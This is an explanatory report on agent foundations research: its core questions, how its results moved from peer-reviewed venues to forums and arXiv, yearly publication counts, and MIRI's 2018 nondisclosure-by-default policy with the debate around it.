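# How agent foundations research moved from peer review to forums and arXiv

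## What is agent foundations research, and what are the ways to publish it?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of how an idealized reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and model a world that contains it. Most of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI wanted to prepare for aligning advanced AI, which means building it to reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have posted much of this work on public discussion sites and on arXiv, a free online server for research papers, often without sending it to a refereed journal.

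The founding document is a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed it to distinguish it from a second agenda the institute was about to start, according to a 2016 note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Soares and Fallenstein explain their preference for theory with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why a practical chess program should work. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description of general intelligence before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

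### Two of the field's questions

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to introduce the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and choose the presses that score highest. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Her choice is part of that environment, so she has no such function to maximize. She is also too small to store a complete model of her environment, can alter herself, and is made of the same material as everything around her.

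Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about money, and knows her own workings well enough to be certain that she will take the $5. The usual way to value the $10 is to condition on taking it, but she gives that event probability zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. A program that reasons by proof does worse, because it actually takes the $5. It searches for proofs about what each bill would yield, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 yields more. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to show that a long enough search finds a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The proof is valid because the program does take the $5, which makes the statement "it takes the $10" false, and in logic a false statement implies anything.

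Learning raises a related difficulty. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis in a collection a prior weight and updates the weights as evidence comes in. Many theorems about such learners assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is in the collection. Emmy cannot assume this. Without realizability, the learner's total logarithmic loss (a standard penalty for bad probabilistic predictions) still exceeds that of any hypothesis *h* in its collection by at most log(1/π(*h*)), where π(*h*) is the prior weight of *h*. But the weights may oscillate forever, and the learner's probabilities may be badly calibrated. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel first published as forum posts, is one attempt to get stronger guarantees without realizability.

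The other question concerns mathematics that nobody has proved yet. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation, which no person or real computer can be.

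Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) can earn unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a finite amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion and derive many properties from the criterion. For instance, the algorithm's beliefs are logically consistent in the limit, and if the late digits of π are hard to predict, it comes to assign about 10% to each possible digit. They concede that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, that its guarantees hold only in the long run, and that the whole account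 is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Who does the work, and why it is hard to place

MIRI staff wrote all the papers above, but others work in the field too. Much of the work appears on the discussion site LessWrong, whose *Agent Foundations* page lists posts by MIRI staff alongside posts by John Wentworth, who works outside MIRI, and the announcement of a new organization called Orthogonal. Another group, Dovetail, describes its mission as foundational mathematics about the nature of AI agents.

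Agent foundations researchers produce theorems, proposed definitions, and a good deal of philosophical argument about which definition is the right one. For example, *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes the question of whether anyone can find a formal definition of optimization that handles the key examples. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution in their area, so researchers list properties that a good reasoner ought to have and see which of them can be satisfied at the same time.

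Agent foundations research involves few experiments. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair (2025) writes that he studies agents, which are real things, almost entirely through mathematics, and that he has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents he cares about do not exist yet, and he thinks current models do not show the phenomenon he studies. He compares his approach to that of Alan Turing, who developed the theory of computation to understand real computing and did not need laboratory results.

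In the top-rated comment under Altair's post, an anonymous critic attacked this. The critic pointed out that humans and present-day AI models are both available for testing, and that a theory explaining nothing about either gives little reason for confidence about future systems. The critic also suggested that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition. Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that began as pure thought, from Galileo's relativity to Turing machines. The critic replied that scientists then tested such ideas rigorously against observation and discarded many. The reply has force because Turing's example shows that the method can work but is little evidence of how often it does. The dispute matters for publication because a referee can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but competent people in the field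 disagree about how to judge whether those definitions capture anything about real agents.

### The routes to publication

If a *journal* editor thinks a manuscript is worth considering, they send it to a few experts, usually anonymous, who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Several rounds of review may follow over months or years. The journal's version becomes the permanent one that people cite, and other researchers can respond with a published comment or a paper of their own.

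In computer science, *conferences* have much of the importance that journals have in other fields. A programme committee assigns each submission to several reviewers and decides by a fixed date, often after a short written reply from the authors. The audience can ask questions at the talk, later criticism appears in new papers, and the proceedings are normally a permanent record. *Workshops* are smaller meetings, often attached to a conference, with lighter review and more tolerance for unfinished ideas. Many deliberately keep no formal proceedings so that authors can still submit the work to a conference later. A workshop paper may then survive only as a file on a website.

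An institution publishes a *technical report* under its own name and gives it a number. Colleagues may read it first, but no outside editor has to approve it. Readers can cite the report by its number for as long as the institution keeps it available, and they respond by writing to the authors or publishing elsewhere. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda was MIRI technical report 2014–8 before it became a chapter in a Springer anthology.

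Moderators check that a *preprint* submitted to arXiv is in the relevant subject area and likely to interest professional researchers, according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*. If it looks acceptable, they do nothing and it goes online. They have neither the capacity nor the expertise to referee it, heise online reported. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. That rule does not cover ordinary mistakes in proofs. arXiv has no comment section, so criticism has to appear somewhere else. Each paper gets a permanent identifier, and earlier versions stay available when the authors revise it.

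arXiv's computer science section now accepts survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, a practice announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). Ordinary research papers are exempt. The change matters for agent foundations because some of the field's best-known texts are surveys of open problems. Demski and Garrabrant call *Embedded Agency* an "informal survey", and a similar manuscript might well need to pass peer review before arXiv would accept it today.

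A *forum post* can go online within minutes. On LessWrong, the author decides when to publish, and any registered user can reply or vote. The Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research that the same team opened in 2018, is more selective. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, about 50 to 100 members may post without review. Other submissions enter a queue, and the administrators promise to decide within three days and to give at least a one-sentence explanation if they refuse. The submission appears on LessWrong either way, so review affects its prominence but not whether it is public. A post has a stable link, but its author can keep editing the text, so a reader who follows a citation may find a different version from the one the citing author saw.

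With *private circulation*, the author picks the readers, and no one else can respond to the work or cite it. MIRI has relied on this for much of its research since 2018, when it adopted a policy of keeping results internal unless it explicitly decides to release them.

The same result can be published in several of these ways. Garrabrant and colleagues posted *Logical Induction* on arXiv in September 2016 and issued it that month as report TR16-154 of the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, a report series in theoretical computer science. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared in the proceedings of TARK, a refereed conference on rationality and knowledge. MIRI's website still labels the full paper, which is more than 120 pages long, a preprint. Referees have therefore reviewed some of the work, but they may not have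 checked all the proofs in the full paper.

### Public and checked

Discussions of this field often do not distinguish between whether a result is public and whether independent experts have checked it. Experts are independent here if the authors did not choose them and they are not involved in the work. The table sorts the routes by the work's status on the day the author releases it.

| | Independent experts have checked it | No independent check yet |
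|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can read it** | Journal article; conference paper; workshop paper (lighter check) | Technical report; arXiv preprint; forum post |
| **Only chosen readers can see it** | Manuscript under review that the authors have not posted | Internal result; privately circulated draft |

People sometimes call both forum posts and undisclosed results "unpublished", but a stranger can point out a mistake in a post the same day, while only people the authors invite can criticize an undisclosed result. A qualified reader may later check a post's full argument, though the forum's procedure doesn't ensure that anyone will. The Alignment Forum's FAQ describes its "distributed rating of quality" as "peer review", with quotation marks around the term. Votes and comments may serve some of the same purposes as peer review, but no editor has asked a particular expert to read the whole argument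 and report on it.

### What peer review is for

The most obvious purpose of peer review is to find errors. *Logical Induction* has about fifty pages of proofs in its appendices, and few casual readers will check them line by line. A referee has agreed to check them, but referees also skim, and acceptance doesn't guarantee that a proof is right.

Referees also make authors address earlier work. An author who has reinvented something from the 1960s may learn this from a referee before publication. Garrabrant and colleagues trace their list of desirable properties back to I. J. Good in 1950, Haim Gaifman in 1964 and Ian Hacking in 1967. Forum authors may also discuss earlier work, but no one can hold back a post until they do.

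A report from a referee who failed to follow the argument can also improve the writing, though this benefit is less certain in agent foundations. In MIRI's 2018 research update, director Nate Soares complained that AI seemed to have no venue for announcing that one had become a little less confused about something. He added that the papers he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about. If he is right, trying to satisfy referees can lead researchers to leave out the explanation that a newcomer needs.

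Peer review also helps readers choose what to read, because acceptance suggests that a paper is worth their time. The Alignment Forum tries to do the same by restricting who may post and letting members promote work they think is good. arXiv's moderators make little attempt to guide readers this way.

Finally, peer review certifies work for hiring committees and funders who cannot evaluate it themselves. They may be unable to follow a proof about logical inductors, but they can see that a journal accepted it, and that acceptance is as reliable as the referees' judgment. arXiv itself now relies on peer review for computer science surveys. It requires proof of acceptance and will probably reject surveys submitted without it, The Decoder reported.

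## Where did the work appear, and when did that change?

MIRI's own records give little support for the idea that agent foundations research once relied on peer review. MIRI lists eleven agent foundations papers for 2013, none of which appeared in a journal or at a conference or workshop. Conference papers became common only in 2015, the year MIRI also launched a research forum. After 2017 the number of new papers of every kind fell sharply, and most of what MIRI still made public was forum posts.

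### How the early work came out

MIRI was mainly an outreach organization until early 2013, when it decided to focus on technical research, according to its *2013 in Review*. By then, people had been working on decision theory in public for several years. Researchers who mostly did not work for MIRI, such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, developed updateless decision theory on LessWrong and on a mailing list that grew out of a March 2010 MIRI workshop. In this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. This part of the field started on a forum and had no earlier period of peer-reviewed publication.

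In 2013 MIRI held five research workshops, and 35 researchers attended at least one. Fifteen had a PhD, and three were assistant professors or higher. MIRI noted that most participants were under 30 and had published little, and that more experienced people would probably be better at writing up results for peer review. The December workshop produced seven technical reports, all of which MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) called "uncommonly short".

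MIRI did publish in journals at the time, but on other subjects. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists four papers on topics such as embryo selection and the race to develop AI, all written for journals and two already published. MIRI staff also wrote chapters for a peer-reviewed Springer book on the singularity. The institute therefore knew how to get work through peer review, and in 2013 it did so for its strategy research but not for its mathematics.

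### The yearly counts

The table below counts the entries in MIRI's full publication list. An entry counts as agent foundations if it uses mathematics or philosophical argument to study how an idealized agent should form beliefs, make decisions, learn what to value or accept correction. It also counts if MIRI filed it under one of its agent foundations topics in an annual review. Forecasting, strategy, ethics, tutorials, bibliographies and work on MIRI's separate machine learning agenda do not count.

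Each entry counts once, in the year MIRI lists it under, usually the year of the first version. If MIRI gives several versions, the entry goes in the leftmost column that fits any of them. A conference here means a stand-alone meeting that selects papers, and a workshop means one held within a larger conference. MIRI lists the full *Logical Induction*, an abridged report and the TARK paper separately, so they count as three. The list leaves out forum posts, so the last column comes from MIRI's annual reviews and is not in the totals.

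| Year | Journal | Conference | Edited book | Workshop | Report, draft or arXiv only | Total papers | Posts MIRI mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 | First post of a series |
| 2014 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 | Rest of that series |
| 2015 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 139 |
| 2016 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 | No count |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | About 10 named |
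| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | About 30 named |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No count |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Two large projects |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No count |
| Total | 3 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 34 | 57 | |

MIRI listed 44 papers from 2013 to 2016. Of these, 26 were reports, drafts or arXiv preprints and 6 were workshop papers, together 73% of the total. Only 1 of the 23 papers from 2013 and 2014 reached a journal or conference, compared with 12 of 27 from 2015 to 2017 and 1 of 7 from 2018 to 2021. If the field had a refereed period, it was roughly 2015 to 2017, and even then fewer than half of MIRI's papers were refereed.

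The drop in the number of papers was larger than the shift in venue. MIRI listed ten or more papers a year until 2016, six for 2017 and never more than three a year after that. If it had only stopped sending papers to conferences, the arXiv column would have grown, but it shrank.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Leaving out the papers about human values and about correcting an AI would remove three of the eleven conference papers and four of the seven workshop papers. The last conference paper would then date from 2017, so the decline would look slightly steeper. MIRI's own total for 2014 is 14, which differs from the total here mainly because MIRI assigned a few papers to different years and counted a series of posts by Rob Bensinger as one "semi-technical" report.

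The choice of year matters more for journals. The three journal papers are in the rows for 2016 and 2017 because their first versions date from those years. Two came out in 2019 and 2020, and MIRI lists the third, by Kosoy and Appel, as forthcoming with the date 2020. If papers were counted by publication date, MIRI's journal papers would begin just as its other papers were becoming rare.

MIRI's researchers were still working in 2020, despite the zero for that year. MIRI (2019) told donors that most of its work was not public-facing, a result of the nondisclosure policy. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) described Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as the institute's most interesting public work of the year. Both began as forum posts. MIRI also warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so the table, which measures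 only what MIRI published, is a poor guide to how much it discovered.

### The forums

MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public site for technical discussion, in 2015, according to *2015 in review* (Bourgon, 2016). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 2014, but Malo Bourgon's date is more likely to be right because he was MIRI's chief operating officer and was writing soon after the launch. He reported that MIRI researchers and collaborators wrote 139 top-level posts on the forum in 2015. MIRI also had more conference papers that year than in any other, which suggests that the forum did not at first replace conferences.

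Researchers posted results on the forum at an earlier stage. For example, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about how proof length relates to counterfactuals (what would have happened had the agent acted differently). Others revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. This exchange would have been of little use to a conference, but it could save another researcher from trying the same idea.

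Bourgon named four bodies of work from 2015 that MIRI had not yet formally published. Their later histories differ:

- Kosoy's theory of optimal estimators, which deals with good approximations to quantities that are too hard to compute, went from the forum to arXiv in 2016 and then to a journal.
- Functional decision theory, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reached arXiv in 2017.
- Benya Fallenstein's results on modal universes, a logical setting for decision problems, do not appear on MIRI's publication list.
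- The results on logical counterfactuals by Garrabrant, Eisenstat and three others are not on the list either.

So even in the years when MIRI wrote the most papers, some of its results existed only as posts.

Posts could also appear much faster than papers. In its October 2016 newsletter, MIRI (2016) announced *Logical Induction* and four new forum posts that extended it. One was about inductors that trust their own limits, and another showed that the set of logical inductors is not convex (roughly, that blending two of them does not always give another). The short refereed version of the paper came out the following year.

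The Alignment Forum opened in beta in July 2018 and launched fully in October. Agent foundations researchers shared the site with people working on other approaches to alignment. In its review of 2018, MIRI named about 30 shorter pieces of agent foundations work, most of them posts, while its publication list has two papers for that year. The posts include a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which modeling the other player reduces a player's payoff, and Eisenstat's result on how agents that are uncertain about mathematics can trust their successors. MIRI described the year's public results as interesting but not groundbreaking. Many may have been too small to be papers, although MIRI had issued very short results as numbered reports in 2013.

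### The routes of individual works

The next table traces some of the field's best-known works. The venues for MIRI's papers come from its publication list.

| Work | First public version | Refereed version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles | MIRI report and arXiv, 2015 | Abridged paper at LORI, 2015 | Under a year |
| Bounded Löb's theorem | arXiv, February 2016 | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | Over three years |
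| Logical induction | arXiv, September 2016 | Short paper at TARK, 2017 | About ten months |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus* | Public by March 2017 | *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | About three years |
| *Functional Decision Theory* | arXiv, October 2017 | None listed | |
| *Embedded Agency* | Posts, 2018; arXiv, February 2019 | None listed | |
| Cartesian frames | Posts, 2020; arXiv, September 2021 | None listed | |
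| Finite factored sets | Talk and arXiv paper, 2021 | None listed | |
| Bounded inductive rationality | 2023 | TARK, 2023 | Under a year |

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano devised *reflective oracles*, which let an agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself without paradox. An abridged paper appeared in the proceedings of LORI, a meeting on logic and rationality. A year later, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory, which is how players can learn about each other when each player's hypotheses must include the others' true strategies. They presented the solution at UAI, which MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) calls a top AI conference.

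Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. He applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Critch showed that if the players are programs that can read each other's source code, many kinds of program with limited resources can cooperate in a single round without being exploitable. A logic journal accepted this result, which came directly from MIRI's agenda, though the journal version took more than three years to appear and has a new title.

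Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run, including inside someone else's prediction of it. A philosophy journal rejected the long paper on the theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, so it never appeared in a refereed venue. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein presented a shorter companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in 2017, and in late 2019 Bensinger announced that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it.

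MIRI lists only arXiv versions of *Embedded Agency* and the papers on Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. Garrabrant proposed Cartesian frames as a successor to the usual model, in which an agent and its environment are separate from the start. MIRI announced them as a sequence of posts, and the arXiv paper followed about a year later. Finite factored sets are his method for inferring the order of events from which variables are independent. Both papers contain a good deal of mathematics, so a lack of formal results can't explain why they have no refereed version. Because MIRI's list does not record submissions, it is unclear whether referees rejected these papers or never saw them.

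The usual order of publication had changed by 2019. In 2015 a typical paper began as a MIRI technical report, went on arXiv and then appeared in shortened form at a conference. In 2019 *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about trained systems that develop their own goals, came out as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. MIRI planned to release the PDF with the last post. By July, according to MIRI's newsletter, the paper was on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong.

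Refereed papers continued to appear elsewhere. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer presented *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* at TARK in 2023. Their theory covers agents that face a long series of decisions and cannot work out every logical consequence of what they know. Roughly, such an agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict high rewards and follow those that turn out to yield them. The paper extends the problem addressed in *Logical Induction* from beliefs to choices. *Logical Induction* had appeared at TARK six years earlier, and the conference was evidently still accepting this kind of work after MIRI had mostly stopped writing papers.

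### The reasons researchers gave

The earliest recorded complaint is about how long papers took to produce. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents, which asks how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does, took about two months of researchers' time. MIRI then tried a less time-consuming way to describe its next open problem. Yudkowsky wrote down his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Bensinger worked with several others to turn them into clearer posts for LessWrong, the first of which came out in December 2013. MIRI wanted to free its few researchers from writing and hoped to hire more people to do the explaining.

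Over the next few years, MIRI wavered on how much to prioritize writing papers. It held only one research workshop in 2014, partly to give staff time to write up existing results. In August 2016 it still had a backlog of results and made writing papers a priority, because it expected them to interest researchers in computer science, economics, logic and decision theory. Two months later, in a public question-and-answer session, Soares said the time spent drafting papers and research proposals was one of MIRI's main mistakes that year. By March 2017 MIRI had lowered the priority of both paper-writing and academic outreach.

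Other changes at MIRI also contributed to this shift. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had believed. MIRI planned to keep a new line of exploratory research private until at least late 2017, partly out of concern that the results might speed up AI development. Soares expected fewer new public results than in 2015 and 2016. In a footnote, MIRI acknowledged that writing for outsiders takes time but added that the benefits of the writing process and the finished papers often outweigh the time spent.

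Soares complained in a footnote to MIRI's November 2018 research update that AI has no venue for work on becoming less confused. He called this perhaps his main discomfort with academic publishing. He thought the venue was missing partly because a clearer view usually sounds obvious once someone states it, which makes it hard to present as an impressive practical advance.

This argument has some merit, because a conference referee has to decide whether a paper makes a contribution and can easily undervalue a definition that seems obvious in hindsight. In the same update, Soares argued that *Logical Induction* mattered less for any particular theorem than for giving a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. AI researchers rarely organize their abstracts and introductions around a change of that kind.

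But the publication record limits how much the objection can explain. Soares was writing about AI venues, and much of this work belongs at least as much to logic, philosophy or economics. TARK, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* and *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted papers from MIRI's program, including one that Soares co-wrote. UAI also accepted two in 2016. These papers succeeded because they contained a theorem or joined an existing debate, which fits his point that referees reward results more than clearing up confusion. Authors could still have put the result in a paper and described how they reached it in a post, much as Garrabrant did in his history of how logical induction developed.

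The timing also counts against a lack of venues as the main cause. MIRI had decided to write fewer papers more than a year and a half before Soares published the footnote, and it said at the time that this was because papers took up researchers' hours. Soares may have held the view in the footnote before he published it. He also wrote in 2018 that he was not putting much time into papers and that one on a solution to the original tiling problem would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI still described that paper as forthcoming in its review of that year, but the paper is not on MIRI's publication list.

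The time it takes to write a paper and the difficulty of publishing it are related, because two months of drafting is harder to justify if a researcher expects referees to miss the point. Even so, the two explanations suggest different remedies. MIRI needed more writers if time was the obstacle, and it tried to arrange that in 2013. If the obstacle was that no venue valued the work, someone had to create one, and nobody seriously tried until 2025.

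### Who publishes the work now

MIRI no longer publishes much agent foundations research. The last such papers on its list are the two that Garrabrant and his co-authors posted in September 2021. The papers section of MIRI's blog goes directly from a transcript of his talk on finite factored sets to a research agenda on AI governance. The institute turned toward policy and communication in 2024. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for technical knowledge could adapt.

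MIRI lists seven publications for 2024 and 2025, on subjects such as international agreements and the evaluation of AI systems. Five are on arXiv and two are MIRI technical reports, and MIRI lists no journal or conference for any of them. Governance research has plenty of journals, so this makes it less likely that the unusual form of agent foundations results was the only thing keeping MIRI's papers out of refereed venues.

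Agent foundations research now comes from a more scattered group. Alex Altair and other independent researchers post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University when they wrote their TARK paper with Demski, and academics like them have career reasons to publish at refereed conferences. Kosoy and her collaborators have written up some of infra-Bayesianism as papers. No list like MIRI's covers all these authors, so we can't extend the yearly counts to 2026 on the same basis.

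## What did MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy change?

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a policy it called *nondisclosed-by-default*, under which most of its results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. For most of MIRI's research, this reversed the practice of most research groups, which publish a result unless someone has a reason to hold it back.

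The announcement largely made an existing practice official. MIRI (2018) wrote in its review of 2017 that it had been withholding more and more of its results since early that year. It had worried about individual results for even longer. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member quoted in the announcement, recalled that the institute had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who compares AI safety organizations for donors each year, knew of something MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010.

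### Which work the policy covered

MIRI most wanted to keep private a group of projects it had started in 2017, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Developers build most current AI systems by *gradient descent*, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. The resulting mechanism is hard to understand because nobody designed it. MIRI hoped to find another foundation for optimization that would apply as widely but be transparent from the start. Its researchers would test their intuitions by writing software, much of it in Haskell. MIRI described these aims in the announcement but said it would not share the technical details anytime soon.

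Agent foundations research continued alongside the new projects, and some of it stayed public, including *Embedded Agency* in 2018 and the posts on Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism in 2020. But the policy applied to this research too. In its 2020 strategy update, MIRI wrote that most of its work outside the 2017 projects was nondisclosed by default.

MIRI's yearly ratings of its own public research give some idea of the policy's effect. They scored progress in several areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, made the predictions and ratings for 2018.

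| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 predicted | 2018 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models (how an agent can represent a world larger than itself) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (how an agent can trust a successor or helper) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to stop an agent's parts from working against each other) | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | 2 | 2 |

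Public progress in 2018 fell short of Garrabrant's predictions in three of the four areas. MIRI noted that more of the year's research had stayed private than he expected, so withholding probably explains part of the shortfall. It does not explain everything in the table, since MIRI had predicted the fall in embedded world-models from 5 to 2 in 2017. MIRI also warned that the ratings did not measure its overall progress. It stopped making such predictions after 2018 because it could not tell what it would decide to disclose.

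### Haste and the cost of explaining

MIRI thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe before anyone understood how to align it, so it wanted the important insights as soon as possible. Explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders would take time away from finding new ones. MIRI also believed that most people working on AI safety were already trying to influence or expand the field, and that its own researchers were better suited to working directly on the problem.

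MIRI doubted that outsiders would gain much from its early ideas anyway. Soares thought MIRI's current research was, at best, like the notes of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations and diagrams about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's intuitions in a few equations, and most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares also often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it was doing the research.

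These are good reasons to write fewer papers, but they do not require secrecy, since a researcher can post rough notes without spending weeks making them clear. In a comment on the announcement, Donald Hobson suggested that MIRI put material online once it was confident the material was safe, because dedicated readers would work through even rough scraps. To justify withholding the notes as well, MIRI needed to show that publishing them could do harm.

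### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI called its research *deconfusion*, which means making a topic clear enough that people can think about it without talking nonsense. It worried that a clearer understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and it used two pieces of mathematics to explain when this would happen.

MIRI wrote that if its insights turned out to be like *interval arithmetic*, it should share them as widely as possible. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so their calculations contain small errors. In interval arithmetic, a program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number, and rounds the bounds outward so that the true answer cannot fall outside them. For example, if a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, the program can report that its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. This method shows how large the error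 could be but does not make calculations faster, so its inventor could publish it without any risk of speeding up the calculations that AI systems depend on.

Researchers relied heavily on probability theory and statistics when they developed machine learning, and they still use both to understand their algorithms. This is true even though probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. Someone who published probability theory only to help people reason more carefully would also have helped others build AI much later. If alignment theory could also help people build AI, publishing it could do harm as well as good.

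MIRI could not tell in advance which comparison would fit a given insight, because the ideas that follow from it might take five or ten years to appear. It therefore preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time. Waiting would also let it choose whether to tell everyone or only groups it trusted. Caution makes sense because MIRI could release a private result later but could not take back a published one. MIRI acknowledged that delay would leave other researchers less time to build on the result and might lead them to waste effort rediscovering it.

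This argument is in some tension with the comparison with Faraday. If outsiders can do little with MIRI's unfinished ideas, then neither can people trying to build more powerful AI. MIRI could reply that even obscure hints add up over the years, but those hints would help outside alignment researchers too. The important question is which group would benefit more, and the two analogies do not settle it.

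The danger also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. MIRI conceded that if existing methods were close to producing it, a new theory would have little time to influence how people built it. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI was near.

### Thinking in private

MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers have ideas. Soares said that many of them, himself included, avoided lines of thought whose consequences they had not yet examined, because they knew an alignment insight might be dangerous. MIRI had tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that no ideas would be shared outside without a long approval process. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more broadly there.

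David Manheim, another commenter, recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defenses in public because doing so could give attackers ideas. He agreed that keeping what one thinks separate from what one may say is a real burden.

The evidence for this benefit is thin. It consists of MIRI researchers' reports of how the sessions felt, and people can feel freer without having better ideas. MIRI did not compare the results of open and closed groups. The argument also supports private discussion more than it supports a general rule against publication. The policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before sharing it more widely. A rule that every idea would become public after a safety check would have allowed the same, unless the prospect of publication itself inhibited them. MIRI suggested that it partly did, because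 thinking about how others will see one's work takes up attention.

### What MIRI expected to lose

MIRI said the policy would make it harder to attract new researchers and to judge whether they worked well with its staff. Researchers elsewhere would not get its insights as it found them, and MIRI would get less feedback. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take administrative effort and strain relationships.

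MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial. It planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but it thought it would probably experience the other drawbacks in full. It said they were why it had not adopted such a policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and cared less about outreach, and it expected the policy to produce "a significant net speed-up" in its research.

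*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where most commenters on the policy were sympathetic. Ben Pace called secrecy a very bad strategy for building a field but a sensible one for an institute that wanted only to make research progress. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working alone gave him the confidence to ignore what other mathematicians took for granted.

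Other commenters pointed to people who would lose out. Hobson thought many future breakthroughs would come from people who were not yet researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to study its current work to see whether they could do it and to think about the right problems before they arrived. The commenter TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited ambitions, expected to be frustrated if he duplicated MIRI's private findings, but he still thought the policy might be beneficial.

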